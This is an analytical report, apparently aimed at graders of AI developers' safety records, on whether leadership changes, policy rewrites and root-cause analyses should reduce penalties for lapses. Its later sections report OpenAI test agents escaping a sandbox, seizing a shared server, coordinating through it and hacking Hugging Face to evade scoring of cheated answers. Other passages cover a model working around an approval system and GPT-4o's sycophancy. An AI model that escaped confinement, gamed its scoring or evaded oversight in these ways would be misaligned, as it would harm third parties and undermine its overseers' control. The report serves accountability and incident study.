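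The larger the restatement, the more likely the board was to choose someone who had already been a chief executive, had turned round a loss-making company or had a degree from an elite university. It was less likely to choose someone from finance or accounting, even though the failure had been in accounting.

Gomulya and Boeker then looked at how share prices, analysts' forecasts and press coverage changed when a company named its new chief executive. After a restatement of average severity, hiring an experienced chief executive was associated with a share-price gain of about 4% beyond the market's own movement. An elite degree had the broadest appeal, though they counted it among the least informative qualities for judging whether someone could fix the problem. When companies chose successors from finance or accounting after severe restatements, share prices rose slightly, but analysts lowered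 their forecasts and press coverage was more negative. The samples were small, with 36 successions for share prices, 43 for forecasts and 84 for press coverage.

Other studies of investors found similar results. Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015), in *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, found a gain of 3.85% when a company brought in an outsider after financial wrongdoing, and the worst reactions when it named only an interim chief executive or nobody at all. *Consequences of repeated misconduct* compared 141 companies that restated their accounts once with 141 that did so repeatedly. It found that a new chief executive restored a company's standing only if he or she came from outside and the board made the change before it announced the misconduct. Accounting Today (2014) described a study of how strongly share prices respond to a company's earnings news, which indicates whether investors believe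 the figures. The response recovered within about a year among companies that took steps such as replacing their top executives, their auditor or the head of the audit committee.

Companies also try to win back trust in ways that have nothing to do with the lapse. Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014), in *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, went through the press releases of 94 restating companies and a matched group, and identified 1,765 actions meant to build a reputation. All 94 had misreported on purpose, according to Andrews (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, an article from Stanford's business school. Of the 898 announcements made in the year after the restatements, 216 addressed local communities, 189 customers and 54 employees. The other 439 were for investors and lenders, and covered matters such as new executives, internal controls and incentive schemes.

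On average, an announcement raised the share price by about 2%. Investors also reacted more strongly to later earnings figures from the companies that had made the most effort, apparently because they found those figures more believable. Both effects held for announcements to customers and communities as well as for those about governance. It may be sensible for investors to reward goodwill, since a company that customers like will probably earn more. But a safety grader has no reason to give credit for it, because goodwill doesn't help keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

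### Changed conduct

A grader needs to know whether the next lapse becomes less likely, and the evidence on this is thinner and more discouraging. *What Do the Consequences of Environmental, Social and Governance Failures Tell Us* (2022) used RepRisk's data on 2,581 listed US companies from 2007 to 2018. Chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after a failure, especially if they had served long or the failure was environmental. But replacing them did not reduce the number of failures over the next four years, or the damage to sales, employment or share returns.

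This result could understate the benefit of a new leader. Boards may dismiss chief executives mainly at the companies with the deepest problems, where a successor could improve a lot and still leave a record that looks ordinary. RepRisk also relies on published reports, and journalists tend to watch a company more closely after a scandal, so more of its later lapses may be counted.

*Meet the new boss*, a thesis from Radboud University, used records of legal violations by companies in the S&P 1500 share index between 2000 and 2024. Dismissing the chief executive did not significantly reduce the risk of a repeat violation, and neither did choosing an outsider as the replacement, even though investors reward that choice with a jump in the share price. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is a null result from a thesis.

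Boards' reasons for dismissing people may be part of the explanation. In the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*, the management researcher Aaron Hill calls bringing in an outsider after fraud "a signaling move" and describes dismissal as almost always a financial calculation. A new leader can also make matters worse, since Haunschild and colleagues listed new executives among the causes of forgetting.

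In the earlier example, the odds that a fix had failed started at 1 to 1 and halved with about every 10 months without a lapse. Suppose the grader assumes that replacing only the chief executive has a 20% chance of solving the problem. The odds of failure then start at 4 to 1, so the company needs two more halvings, or about 21 more months without a lapse, to earn the same level of confidence. The 20% figure is a guess, but nothing in the studies supports a higher one.

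Nearly all of this evidence comes from large listed companies with ordinary boards. Replacing a founder who has unusual personal control over an AI developer might change more than replacing a typical chief executive would, but no study has tested this.

### What the law does with a new owner

In law, a company is separate from the people who run it, so its debts and fines stay with it when the chief executive leaves. The company also keeps its liabilities when someone buys its shares. Under US law, someone who buys only the assets usually does not take on the seller's liabilities. The main exceptions, which lawyers call successor liability, apply when the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the sale amounted to a merger, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the parties meant to cheat the seller's creditors.

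EU competition law has a broader rule, called economic continuity. A successor can be liable for the conduct of a company that no longer exists if the two are identical from an economic standpoint (Jones Day, 2019). The rule is meant to stop companies from escaping fines by restructuring (Linklaters, *The CJEU finds that economic successors are liable for cartel damages claims*).

In the EU, a company that buys a cartel member and carries on its business may have to pay for the harm the cartel caused, even if the original legal entity is gone. Finland fined seven companies over an asphalt cartel, although other firms had bought and dissolved three of the original members. The construction company NCC was liable for the conduct of one of these, Interasfaltti, according to Wolters Kluwer. When the City of Vantaa sued for damages, a district court held the successors liable, but an appeal court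 refused to extend economic continuity from fines to damages. In March 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that it does apply to damages (Mondaq's *ECJ Rules On Scope Of Successor Liability In Damages Actions*).

If buyers were held responsible for every crime they uncovered at a company they acquired, they would have a reason not to look. In October 2023 the US Justice Department announced a safe harbor that gives a buyer six months after the deal closes to report such a crime and a year to remedy it, according to Crowell's *DOJ Announces Safe Harbor for Acquirers Who Disclose Pre-Acquisition Misconduct*. A buyer that does both and cooperates can expect the department not to prosecute it. Reporting the crime also does not make the buyer a repeat offender in a later case, according to Troutman.

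The department's National Security Division applied its own version of these terms to White Deer, a private equity firm, and Unicat, a chemicals company it had bought. Between about 2014 and 2021, Unicat made 23 illegal sales to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba, while its owners assured White Deer that it complied with US sanctions. In June 2021 Unicat's new chief executive discovered a pending Iranian deal and cancelled it. White Deer hired lawyers and reported the matter before they had finished investigating.

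In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute White Deer. Unicat also avoided prosecution. By then Unicat had a new owner, a new chief executive and a new compliance programme, and it had dismissed the culpable employees. It still had to give up about $3.3 million, the proceeds of its violations, and pay almost $1.7 million in unpaid customs charges. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty.

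The department has since replaced its separate policies with a single one for all corporate criminal cases (Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026)). The White Deer case therefore illustrates the principle but is not a guide to the current terms.

A grader could borrow from both systems by keeping the lapse on the record of the business that committed it and leaving it off the buyer's record if the buyer had no part in it. If an established company bought a developer with a poor record and reported what it found, the acquired models would keep their history without changing the grade of the buyer's other AI products. The analogy is weaker on fact-finding, because prosecutors can demand documents to check whether the buyer really knew nothing, while a grader has to rely on what the parties publish.

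### Three AI developers

The leadership change at OpenAI in November 2023 almost reversed the usual pattern. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control much more capable AI, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

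OpenAI added safety procedures in the same period, publishing the first version of its safety framework in December 2023 and setting up a board committee on safety in 2024. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited it with strong external testing and a comparatively broad assessment of risks. But they objected that OpenAI's leaders could override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on those risks, and the institute noted that some external testing took place only after broad use inside the company. Resetting the record for "new leadership" would have made little sense here, because the chief executive stayed and several of the people best placed to restrain him left.

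Meta reorganised its AI work in summer 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new division. Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive and controlling shareholder. Meta rose from sixth in the Winter 2025 edition of the index to fourth in the Summer 2026 edition. The institute noted more internal and external evaluations, a more detailed safety framework and payments to outsiders who report catastrophic risks in Meta's systems.

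Some things had not improved. Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, its framework gave the board no power over releases, and it had retreated from its commitment to pause. One reviewer also raised a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, so for that reviewer the new AI leadership evidently had not cleared the company's record. Wang's arrival may have contributed to the improvements, but legal deadlines in the US and EU could explain much of the change without him. Five developers, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached.

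SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, the month after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Elon Musk ran both companies, and Grok continued under its own name. Under a test like economic continuity, this is plainly the same business. White Deer's defence would also fail, because SpaceX's chief executive was running xAI during the lapse.

xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 between the two editions, and its rank from fourth to seventh. For the first time since the index began, it did not return the survey. It did update its safety framework, but reviewers found no defined authority for safety decisions and the institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The evidence cutoff came only four months after the takeover, so the new ownership may have had little to do with the decline. Nothing in the grades suggests that it helped.

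### When a new policy lowers the standard

Some policy changes address a fault, such as OpenAI's new criteria for referring dangerous users to the police, adopted after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A simple test is whether the new policy would have prohibited the earlier conduct more clearly. If it would have allowed that conduct, the company has lowered the standard. One rewrite can address a fault in one clause and lower the standard in another, so a grader has to compare the old and new versions clause by clause.

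Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Reviewers praised the same framework for its detailed risk tiers, a named officer responsible for the policy, outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports.

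Anthropic's reason for the change is that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe. If competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. The company has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

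The index's reviewers objected that such clauses make safety standards depend on the least careful developer. They found similar retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta, and the institute warned of a race to the bottom. Axios cautioned that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That is a reason to judge the objection on its merits rather than by how many reviewers raised it.

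The companies are right that stopping alone may achieve little, but the conditions that let their promises lapse are easier to meet than they sound. Suppose each of OpenAI's eight rivals in the index has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. Four of the eight have no published safety framework. A promise that lapses when any competitor releases such a system is therefore much weaker than one that lapses only when most of them do.

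OpenAI's clause is at least easier to monitor, because the company has promised to announce when it uses the clause. Anthropic largely judges for itself whether it has a "significant lead". A grader could ask both companies to publish in advance the evidence they would rely on.

### Which policy applies to a lapse

A natural rule is to judge conduct by the policy in force at the time and to grade any policy change separately. The table applies this rule to four developers that each release a model without a particular safeguard.

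| What the developer does | Did it break its policy? | Grade for the policy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in January against its own rule, then drops the rule in February | Yes | Falls in February |
| Drops the rule in February, then releases in March | No | Falls in February |
| Releases in January with no rule against it, then adopts one in February | No | Rises in February |
| Never has a rule, and releases in March | No | Low throughout |

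The rule works well for the first developer, which cannot erase a broken promise by withdrawing it afterwards. It is also fair to the third. If a grader judged the January release by the February standard, every improvement would expose a company to new penalties for its past conduct, and companies would learn not to improve their policies.

The second developer is the problem, because it did the same thing as the first but changed its policy beforehand. If a developer loses 0.5 points for breaking a promise and only 0.2 for withdrawing it, any developer that expects to break a promise will withdraw it first. Deducting as much for every withdrawal as for a breach would remove this incentive, but companies would then hesitate to promise anything. A notice period seems better. The grader could keep applying the old policy for six months after a company weakens it, and to any model already in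 training on the date of the change. A developer with a good reason for the change would lose little by waiting.

For Anthropic, this would mean that the earlier promise applied to models in training on 24 February 2026. The company would have broken that promise if its safeguards for those models were inadequate, but not simply by changing the policy. The weaker pause clause would lower the policy's grade, and the new outside reviews would raise it. The index currently combines the retreat and the improvements in one letter grade for Safety Frameworks.

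The penalty for lowering a standard should remain in full until the company restores the standard. Unlike a lapse, which is a past event, a weakened rule affects every release while it is in force.

The rule covers broken promises but not harm. When OpenAI allegedly decided not to alert the Canadian police, it may have followed its referral criteria exactly. Eight people still died, so a grader needs a standard for harm that doesn't depend on the company's own policy. Otherwise, a developer's safest course would be to write undemanding rules and follow them.

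### Conditions for a partial reset

The evidence does not support clearing a record because a company has a new chief executive, a new owner or a rewritten policy. A partial reset would be defensible if outsiders could observe all of the following:

1. The people who made or approved the decision behind the lapse have left, and a published account explains what part they played.
2. Nobody who backed the decision still controls the company, whether as an owner or as an executive.
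3. The new leaders have changed the rule, system or division of authority that failed. After an overruled safety warning, for example, they might give a safety committee the power to stop a release.
4. They have looked for related lapses under their predecessors and disclosed what they found.
5. Any promise that the company broke is still in force, or a stricter one has replaced it.

The third condition also requires evidence that the change keeps working in practice, because an announcement is weak evidence. OpenAI's board change fails the first condition for any lapse under Altman, because he stayed. xAI's takeover fails the second condition for the Grok images, because Musk still controlled the business. Meta's reorganisation also fails the second condition for any decision Zuckerberg backed, but a lapse confined to a manager who has since left could qualify.

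Even when a company meets every condition, the reset should apply only to the part of the penalty that serves as a prediction. If a grader bases half of a lapse's weight on prediction and half on accountability, new leadership could remove at most half. The rest should stay with the business and fade at the normal rate, much as Unicat had to give up its proceeds after the people responsible had left.

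## What a credible root-cause analysis contains

Unless a company publishes an explanation of its lapse, a grader can't tell who approved the decision, which safeguard failed or whether the repair deals with the failure, and so can't check the conditions for a partial reset. A root-cause analysis is supposed to provide that explanation. But hospitals have produced such analyses for decades and have often repeated the same errors afterwards, so a grader should look at what an analysis contains before giving credit for it.

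### From timeline to actions

Investigators read the records, interview the people involved, and draw diagrams of what happened and what contributed to it. They then choose actions to prevent a repeat and plan how to measure whether those actions work, according to *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention*, a review of root-cause analysis in medicine.

A case from OpenAI, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), illustrates the steps. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

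1. Timeline: OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
2. Immediate trigger: The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.
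3. Failed safeguards: The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.
4. Organisational conditions: OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of its release checks. It also had a less formal process for reviewing a model's personality than for reviewing the dangers it already tracked.
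5. Actions tied to causes: OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, which deals with the missing test. It also promised to let faults in behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, which deals with the overruled testers.

An analysis that stops at the trigger can sound complete. xAI blamed a Grok incident in May 2025 on an unauthorised edit to the chatbot's instructions, but that trigger alone doesn't explain why the company's checks let the edit through. A grader can look for such gaps by matching causes with actions. The company has left in place any cause that has no matching action, and it may have been planning anyway to take any action that doesn't address a cause.

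### Five whys and system-based methods

The simplest technique is "five whys", in which the investigator asks why the lapse happened, then why that cause arose, and so on, about five times. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote it. *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (Card, 2016) argues that its popularity does not come from any evidence that it works. One weakness is that each question gets a single answer, so the investigator follows one chain of causes and may never look at the others.

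The technique would have missed a lot in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A five-whys analysis might go like this:

1. Why did the agents get into Hugging Face's systems? They had reached the internet, where they found login details that users had exposed.
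2. Why could they reach the internet? A shared software server in the test environment had a connection that they could misuse.
3. Why could they misuse it? The server had flaws that nobody knew about.
4. Why had OpenAI not found the flaws? It had not tested its research systems often or broadly enough.
5. Why not? It had not expected its models to be so good at finding flaws.

OpenAI had already tried repairing the server, which is the obvious remedy along with testing it more often. On 5 July its responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server, so they rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

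Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a broader method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Investigators map all the people and systems that were supposed to keep a danger under control, from software to senior managers. For each one, they establish what it was responsible for, what information was available and why the decisions seemed reasonable at the time. Then they look for faults in the whole arrangement, such as poor communication between teams. The table is a rough CAST analysis of the Hugging Face case, based on the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

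| Opportunity to intervene | Information available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model training, spring 2026 | Some agents earned rewards for getting round the limits of their tasks | Training reinforced the behaviour |
| An internal team, late May | Saw an agent using the server as a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Those leading the July response did not know of the board or grasp its importance |
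| On-call responders, 27 June | Traced a security alert to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| Incident responders, 5 July | Found that agents had administrator control of the server | Repaired it, and testing resumed two days later |

The five-whys chain identifies the failure as a flawed server. The table also includes a failure to pass on information, since people inside OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks earlier but their knowledge did not reach those in charge in July. Repairing the server would not fix that. It requires a rule about whom staff must tell when agents break their limits and who can keep a test shut down, and OpenAI has said it is writing such rules.

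CAST takes more time than five whys and needs wide access to staff, so an outsider can only approximate it from published facts. Investigators can also protect a colleague by leaving that person's team out of the analysis. The case for CAST rests more on argument than on measured reductions in recurrence.

### The evidence from hospitals

Since 1997, the body that accredits US hospitals has required a root-cause analysis after the most serious events. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from one large teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. A typical team had six to eight members and met once or twice.

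Only 106 of the analyses proposed any solution. The most common solution was training, at 20%, followed by process changes at 19.6% and reminders of existing policy at 15.2%. (The study's abstract gives a total of 731 solutions and its main text gives 499, so the percentages may not be exact.) Relatively few solutions removed the hazard. For example, after a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators concluded that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written". They partly blamed human error and proposed reminding staff of the policy.

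Objects left inside patients, medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body all recurred during the eight years, despite repeated analyses. Kellogg and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the solutions. That is plausible, but they had no comparison hospital and did not check whether staff carried out the solutions. At a hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year, some errors would probably recur even after good analyses, and more might have recurred without any analysis.

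*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that more clearly links a weak solution to a repeat. A hospital put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought in by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later it implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

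The article lists eight faults in the way hospitals use the method, and several of them seem likely at AI developers too. The term "root cause" suggests a single cause, and techniques such as timelines and five whys encourage a simple story. Investigators work for the organisation they are investigating, and they may stop at a cause that suits everyone. They study one incident at a time, so they miss patterns across incidents and organisations. Some causes lie with suppliers the organisation doesn't control, as in the Hugging Face case, where the flawed server software came from another company. Once the report is finished, few people have a reason to follow it up. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

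AI developers have one advantage over hospital investigators, who depend heavily on what staff remember and are willing to tell them. A developer can keep logs of what an agent did and, in many cases, the reasoning it wrote down along the way. But a hospital performs the same operation thousands of times and can see whether a change worked, while a developer may replace a model before it has been used enough to tell.

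*Root Cause Analysis*, an archived primer for US hospitals, also notes that there is little data to support the method. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of inquiries in mental health services, cites work that found the method ill-suited to suicides because they are rare and complicated. An attack by hundreds of cooperating AI agents is at least as unusual. A grader should therefore give a company little credit merely for having done an analysis.

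### A checklist for graders

The hospital evidence and the two OpenAI cases suggest six things to look for.

1. A complete timeline. It should start with the first warning, or with the decision that made the lapse possible, and continue until the repair was finished. It should cover what people knew and decided as well as what the technology did.
2. Evidence. Outsiders need enough figures, records or examples to test the main claims.
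3. Missed warnings. If staff, users or monitoring systems noticed something earlier, the company should explain who received the warning and what they did with it.
4. Management decisions. The account should cover choices about deadlines, staffing, release and restarting work. Job titles are enough, since the aim is to find out how the company decides.
5. Actions with owners and dates. Each action should have a person or team responsible for it and a deadline. Otherwise nobody outside can tell an unfinished action from an abandoned one.
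6. Uncertainty. The company should separate the causes it has confirmed from those it merely suspects.

A grader can check for all six without access to the company. In medicine, *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) similarly used written reports by 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong to rate the strength of their recommendations. A skilled writer could cover all six points and still mislead. Owners and dates are the hardest to fake, because people can ask what happened once the deadlines pass.

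### Four published accounts

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update in the same week, first *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the fuller post that supplied the facts above. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. The technical report on Hugging Face is the longest of the four, at 37 pages.

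| | GPT-4o, first post | GPT-4o, second post | Anthropic | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete timeline | No dates | From release to withdrawal | Yes, with one inconsistent date | Detailed on agents, thinner on staff |
| Evidence | None | Tests described without figures | Code and some error rates | Figures and charts, no prompt or code |
| Missed warnings | None | Testers' doubts | Users' complaints | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |
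| Management decisions | None | The release, but not who approved it | Engineering choices only | Few, with a review still under way |
| Owners and dates | Neither | Neither | Dates for finished repairs only | Neither |
| Uncertainty | None | Cause is an "early assessment" | One suspected effect unconfirmed | Some |

In the first GPT-4o post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A grader with only that explanation would conclude that the company needed to adjust its training. In the second, OpenAI disclosed that testers had raised doubts before the release and that it had gone ahead because trial users liked the model, which it called "the wrong call". Fixing that requires a change to the release process, because new training signals would not stop good trial results from outweighing testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the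 first post "relatively thin" and likened the second to "a good outage postmortem".

The second post still leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and what the trial results were. It lists six process changes, none with an owner or a deadline. If OpenAI carried out its plans at the rate hospitals do, it would complete about three or four of them. The most valuable is the promise to block a release based on testers' judgement, but the public rarely hears about blocked releases, so OpenAI would have to report them for anyone to know it had kept the promise.

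Anthropic's postmortem is a good model for a root-cause analysis. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change on 29 August, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic explained that its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. It also acknowledged that it had not immediately connected a surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's change.

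The postmortem also shows how a company can be honestly wrong about a root cause. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault in how Claude chose its words. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault. Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The postmortem reports both facts, which makes it more reliable than an account that simply declared the problem solved in every model.

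The postmortem also has flaws. Anthropic reported no error rates for the other two bugs, gave both 25 and 26 August as the start date of one of them, and set no deadlines for its planned improvements. More importantly, the lapse concerned the quality of answers. Admitting to garbled text harms a company much less than admitting to a danger, so the postmortem is weak evidence of how candid Anthropic would be about a serious safety lapse.

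The Hugging Face report covers a much more serious lapse, and OpenAI disclosed a good deal that reflects badly on the company, including all three missed warnings. But the table of key events, which runs from 20 April to 20 July, lists mainly what the agents did. The observation in late May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue appear only in the main text. Anyone who relied on the table for the timeline would miss two of the three occasions when staff might have stopped the agents.

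Emily Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents and the agents' messages. OpenAI did quote several of the messages in a blog post that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The most serious gap is in OpenAI's account of its own response. OpenAI did not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue, who approved the restart on 7 July or why the observation in late May went no further. It said it was still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. Taking more time may be reasonable, since the report came out 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and Peerally and colleagues say US hospitals have up to 45 days to complete an analysis. Still, a grader should treat the points on missed warnings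 and management decisions as incomplete until OpenAI publishes that review.

Some of the conclusions also look too favourable to OpenAI. The company called the incident an outlier arising from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Yet by its own account, agents had reached the internet without permission in May and taken over the server in June, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. That looks more like a pattern, which matters to a grader estimating the risk of recurrence.

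OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. For its investigation, it had used hindsight to tune its monitors to better recognise the behaviour in this incident. If the current system had the same tuning, we should expect it to catch this attack, and its success is little evidence that it would catch the next one.

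The explanation of the agents' motive is also incomplete. In the report, OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. In the blog post, it added that most of them already had the answers, and that many carried on because they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour, considered this the main reason for the attack. Protecting the solutions better would not stop an agent that already has them.

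Several of the remedies listed under "Changes made" are tools or rules that OpenAI was still developing. A few are specific enough to check, such as the expectation that staff pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. None has a named owner or a completion date.

### Lawsuits, attackers and redaction

Companies have two legitimate reasons to publish less than the full checklist. An admission may help someone who sues them, and technical details may help someone repeat the attack.

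The legal risk is real. In the week OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it about the incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The subpoena came before the report, so it wasn't a response to it, but a report's wording can still matter in court. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post the same day it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. OpenAI also said it had hired outside experts to assist its lawyers, which can keep some of the experts' work out of court under US law. Neither detail proves that legal caution shaped the report, but a grader should expect such caution to affect what companies admit.

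Attackers could use the technical evidence on the checklist, but they would learn almost nothing from a list of missed warnings or the name of the team responsible for a repair. Lawyers would find the missed warnings and the management decisions most useful. Security is therefore a poor reason for a company to leave out who restarted a test.

A company can deal with much of the problem by publishing a redacted analysis and giving independent reviewers the full one. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including their unedited reasoning. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and the three missed warnings all came before that. Reviewers can vouch only for what they have seen, so a grader should count a redacted point as covered only if a reviewer confirms that the full version addresses it.

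Redaction also makes it harder for other developers to learn from the failure. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. If only the reviewers learn why staff failed to act on a warning, companies with similar test environments can't check whether their own staff would do better. In the public version, the company should therefore describe each failed safeguard in general terms and state what kind of information it removed and why.

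## Which process changes prevent a recurrence

A company can explain a lapse well and still choose a poor remedy. The hospital that implanted the wrong lens twice worked out much of what went wrong the first time, but relied largely on training, a poster and a new protocol to fix it. A common ranking in patient safety puts all three at its lowest level. A grader can use the same ranking to judge an AI developer's fixes before anyone knows whether they worked.

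### Strong, intermediate and weak actions

The ranking is part of *RCA2* ("root cause analyses and actions"), the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's 2015 guidelines for hospitals. It sorts corrective actions by how much they depend on people's attention and memory. Strong actions remove the hazard or make the error impossible. Intermediate actions leave the hazard in place but add checks, staff or software. Weak actions, such as training, warnings or written rules, rely on people to be more careful.

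| Level | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Replace a revolving door in which patients fall | Remove the connection between a test environment and the internet |
| Intermediate | Have two nurses calculate a dose independently | Have a second team run its own tests, with the power to block a release |
| Weak | Have one person check another's calculation, train staff or write a policy | Have a manager approve a release from the product team's report, or revise a guideline |

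Requiring a second approval before a release may be a weak action rather than an intermediate one. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists double checks, in which one person reviews another's calculation, among its weaker actions, alongside warnings and training. Having two people calculate a drug dose without seeing each other's answer is safer, because both would have to make the error. Another approval from someone who had read the same favourable trial results would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision to release the flattering version of GPT-4o.

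The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for each cause. It accepts weak actions until stronger ones are ready.

The ranking fits AI developers less well in one respect. An AI agent may spend hours looking for a gap in a network barrier, whereas patients don't try to defeat a sliding door. A strong action at an AI developer therefore needs much more testing than a new door does, and a barrier with a gap can be worse than a well-run monitor.

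### How regulators close a case

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, distinguishes process measures, which confirm that staff carried out a fix, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. If a developer promises to isolate its test environments, the share of tests run in isolation is a process measure, and the number of agents that still get out is an outcome measure. ASHRM, the professional society for US hospital risk managers, advises a follow-up meeting within 60 days, and audits to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months (*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet*, 2025).

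The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also send inspectors. Its rules for medical devices require manufacturers to investigate the causes of defects, then check that a correction works and does not make the device less safe. Since February 2026, the agency has taken these requirements from the international standard ISO 13485. When FDA finds serious violations, it often sends a warning letter. According to its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), this gives the company a chance to correct them voluntarily before the agency takes enforcement action.

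FDA ends the case with a close-out letter, which it issues only after the company has made the corrections and the agency has verified them, usually through another inspection. A company's statement that it has acted or will act is not enough. FDA never issues a close-out letter for a violation that cannot be corrected.

The FDA has no standard waiting time for closing a warning. It took 42 days to close the one in FDA's *Amy Lightner MD* (2025) and more than three and a half years to close the one in FDA's *DuPont Nutrition USA Inc* (2026). Even then, it told DuPont only that the company "appears" to have addressed the violations. If the agency finds new violations after a close-out letter, it can take enforcement action without further notice.

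Graders of AI companies have no inspectors, but like the FDA, they can refuse to close a case on a promise. They should also reopen cases more readily than the FDA does. A factory may make the same product in the same way for years, so a correction that worked last year will probably work this year. But an AI developer might test a barrier against one model and put a more capable model behind it a month later.

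### OpenAI's fixes and the escape of 20 September

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model for long tasks that had learned to work around the company's approval system during internal use. OpenAI paused use of the model, built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, and replayed some of the earlier misbehaviour to test it. The monitor caught considerably more than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

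In one of those misses, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to log in to some that belonged to other employees. That looks uncomfortably like the activity responders saw on 27 June, when they let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue. A grader should ask for a list of what a monitor missed as well as the company's opinion of how serious the misses were. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing examples.

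After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the changes meant to last.

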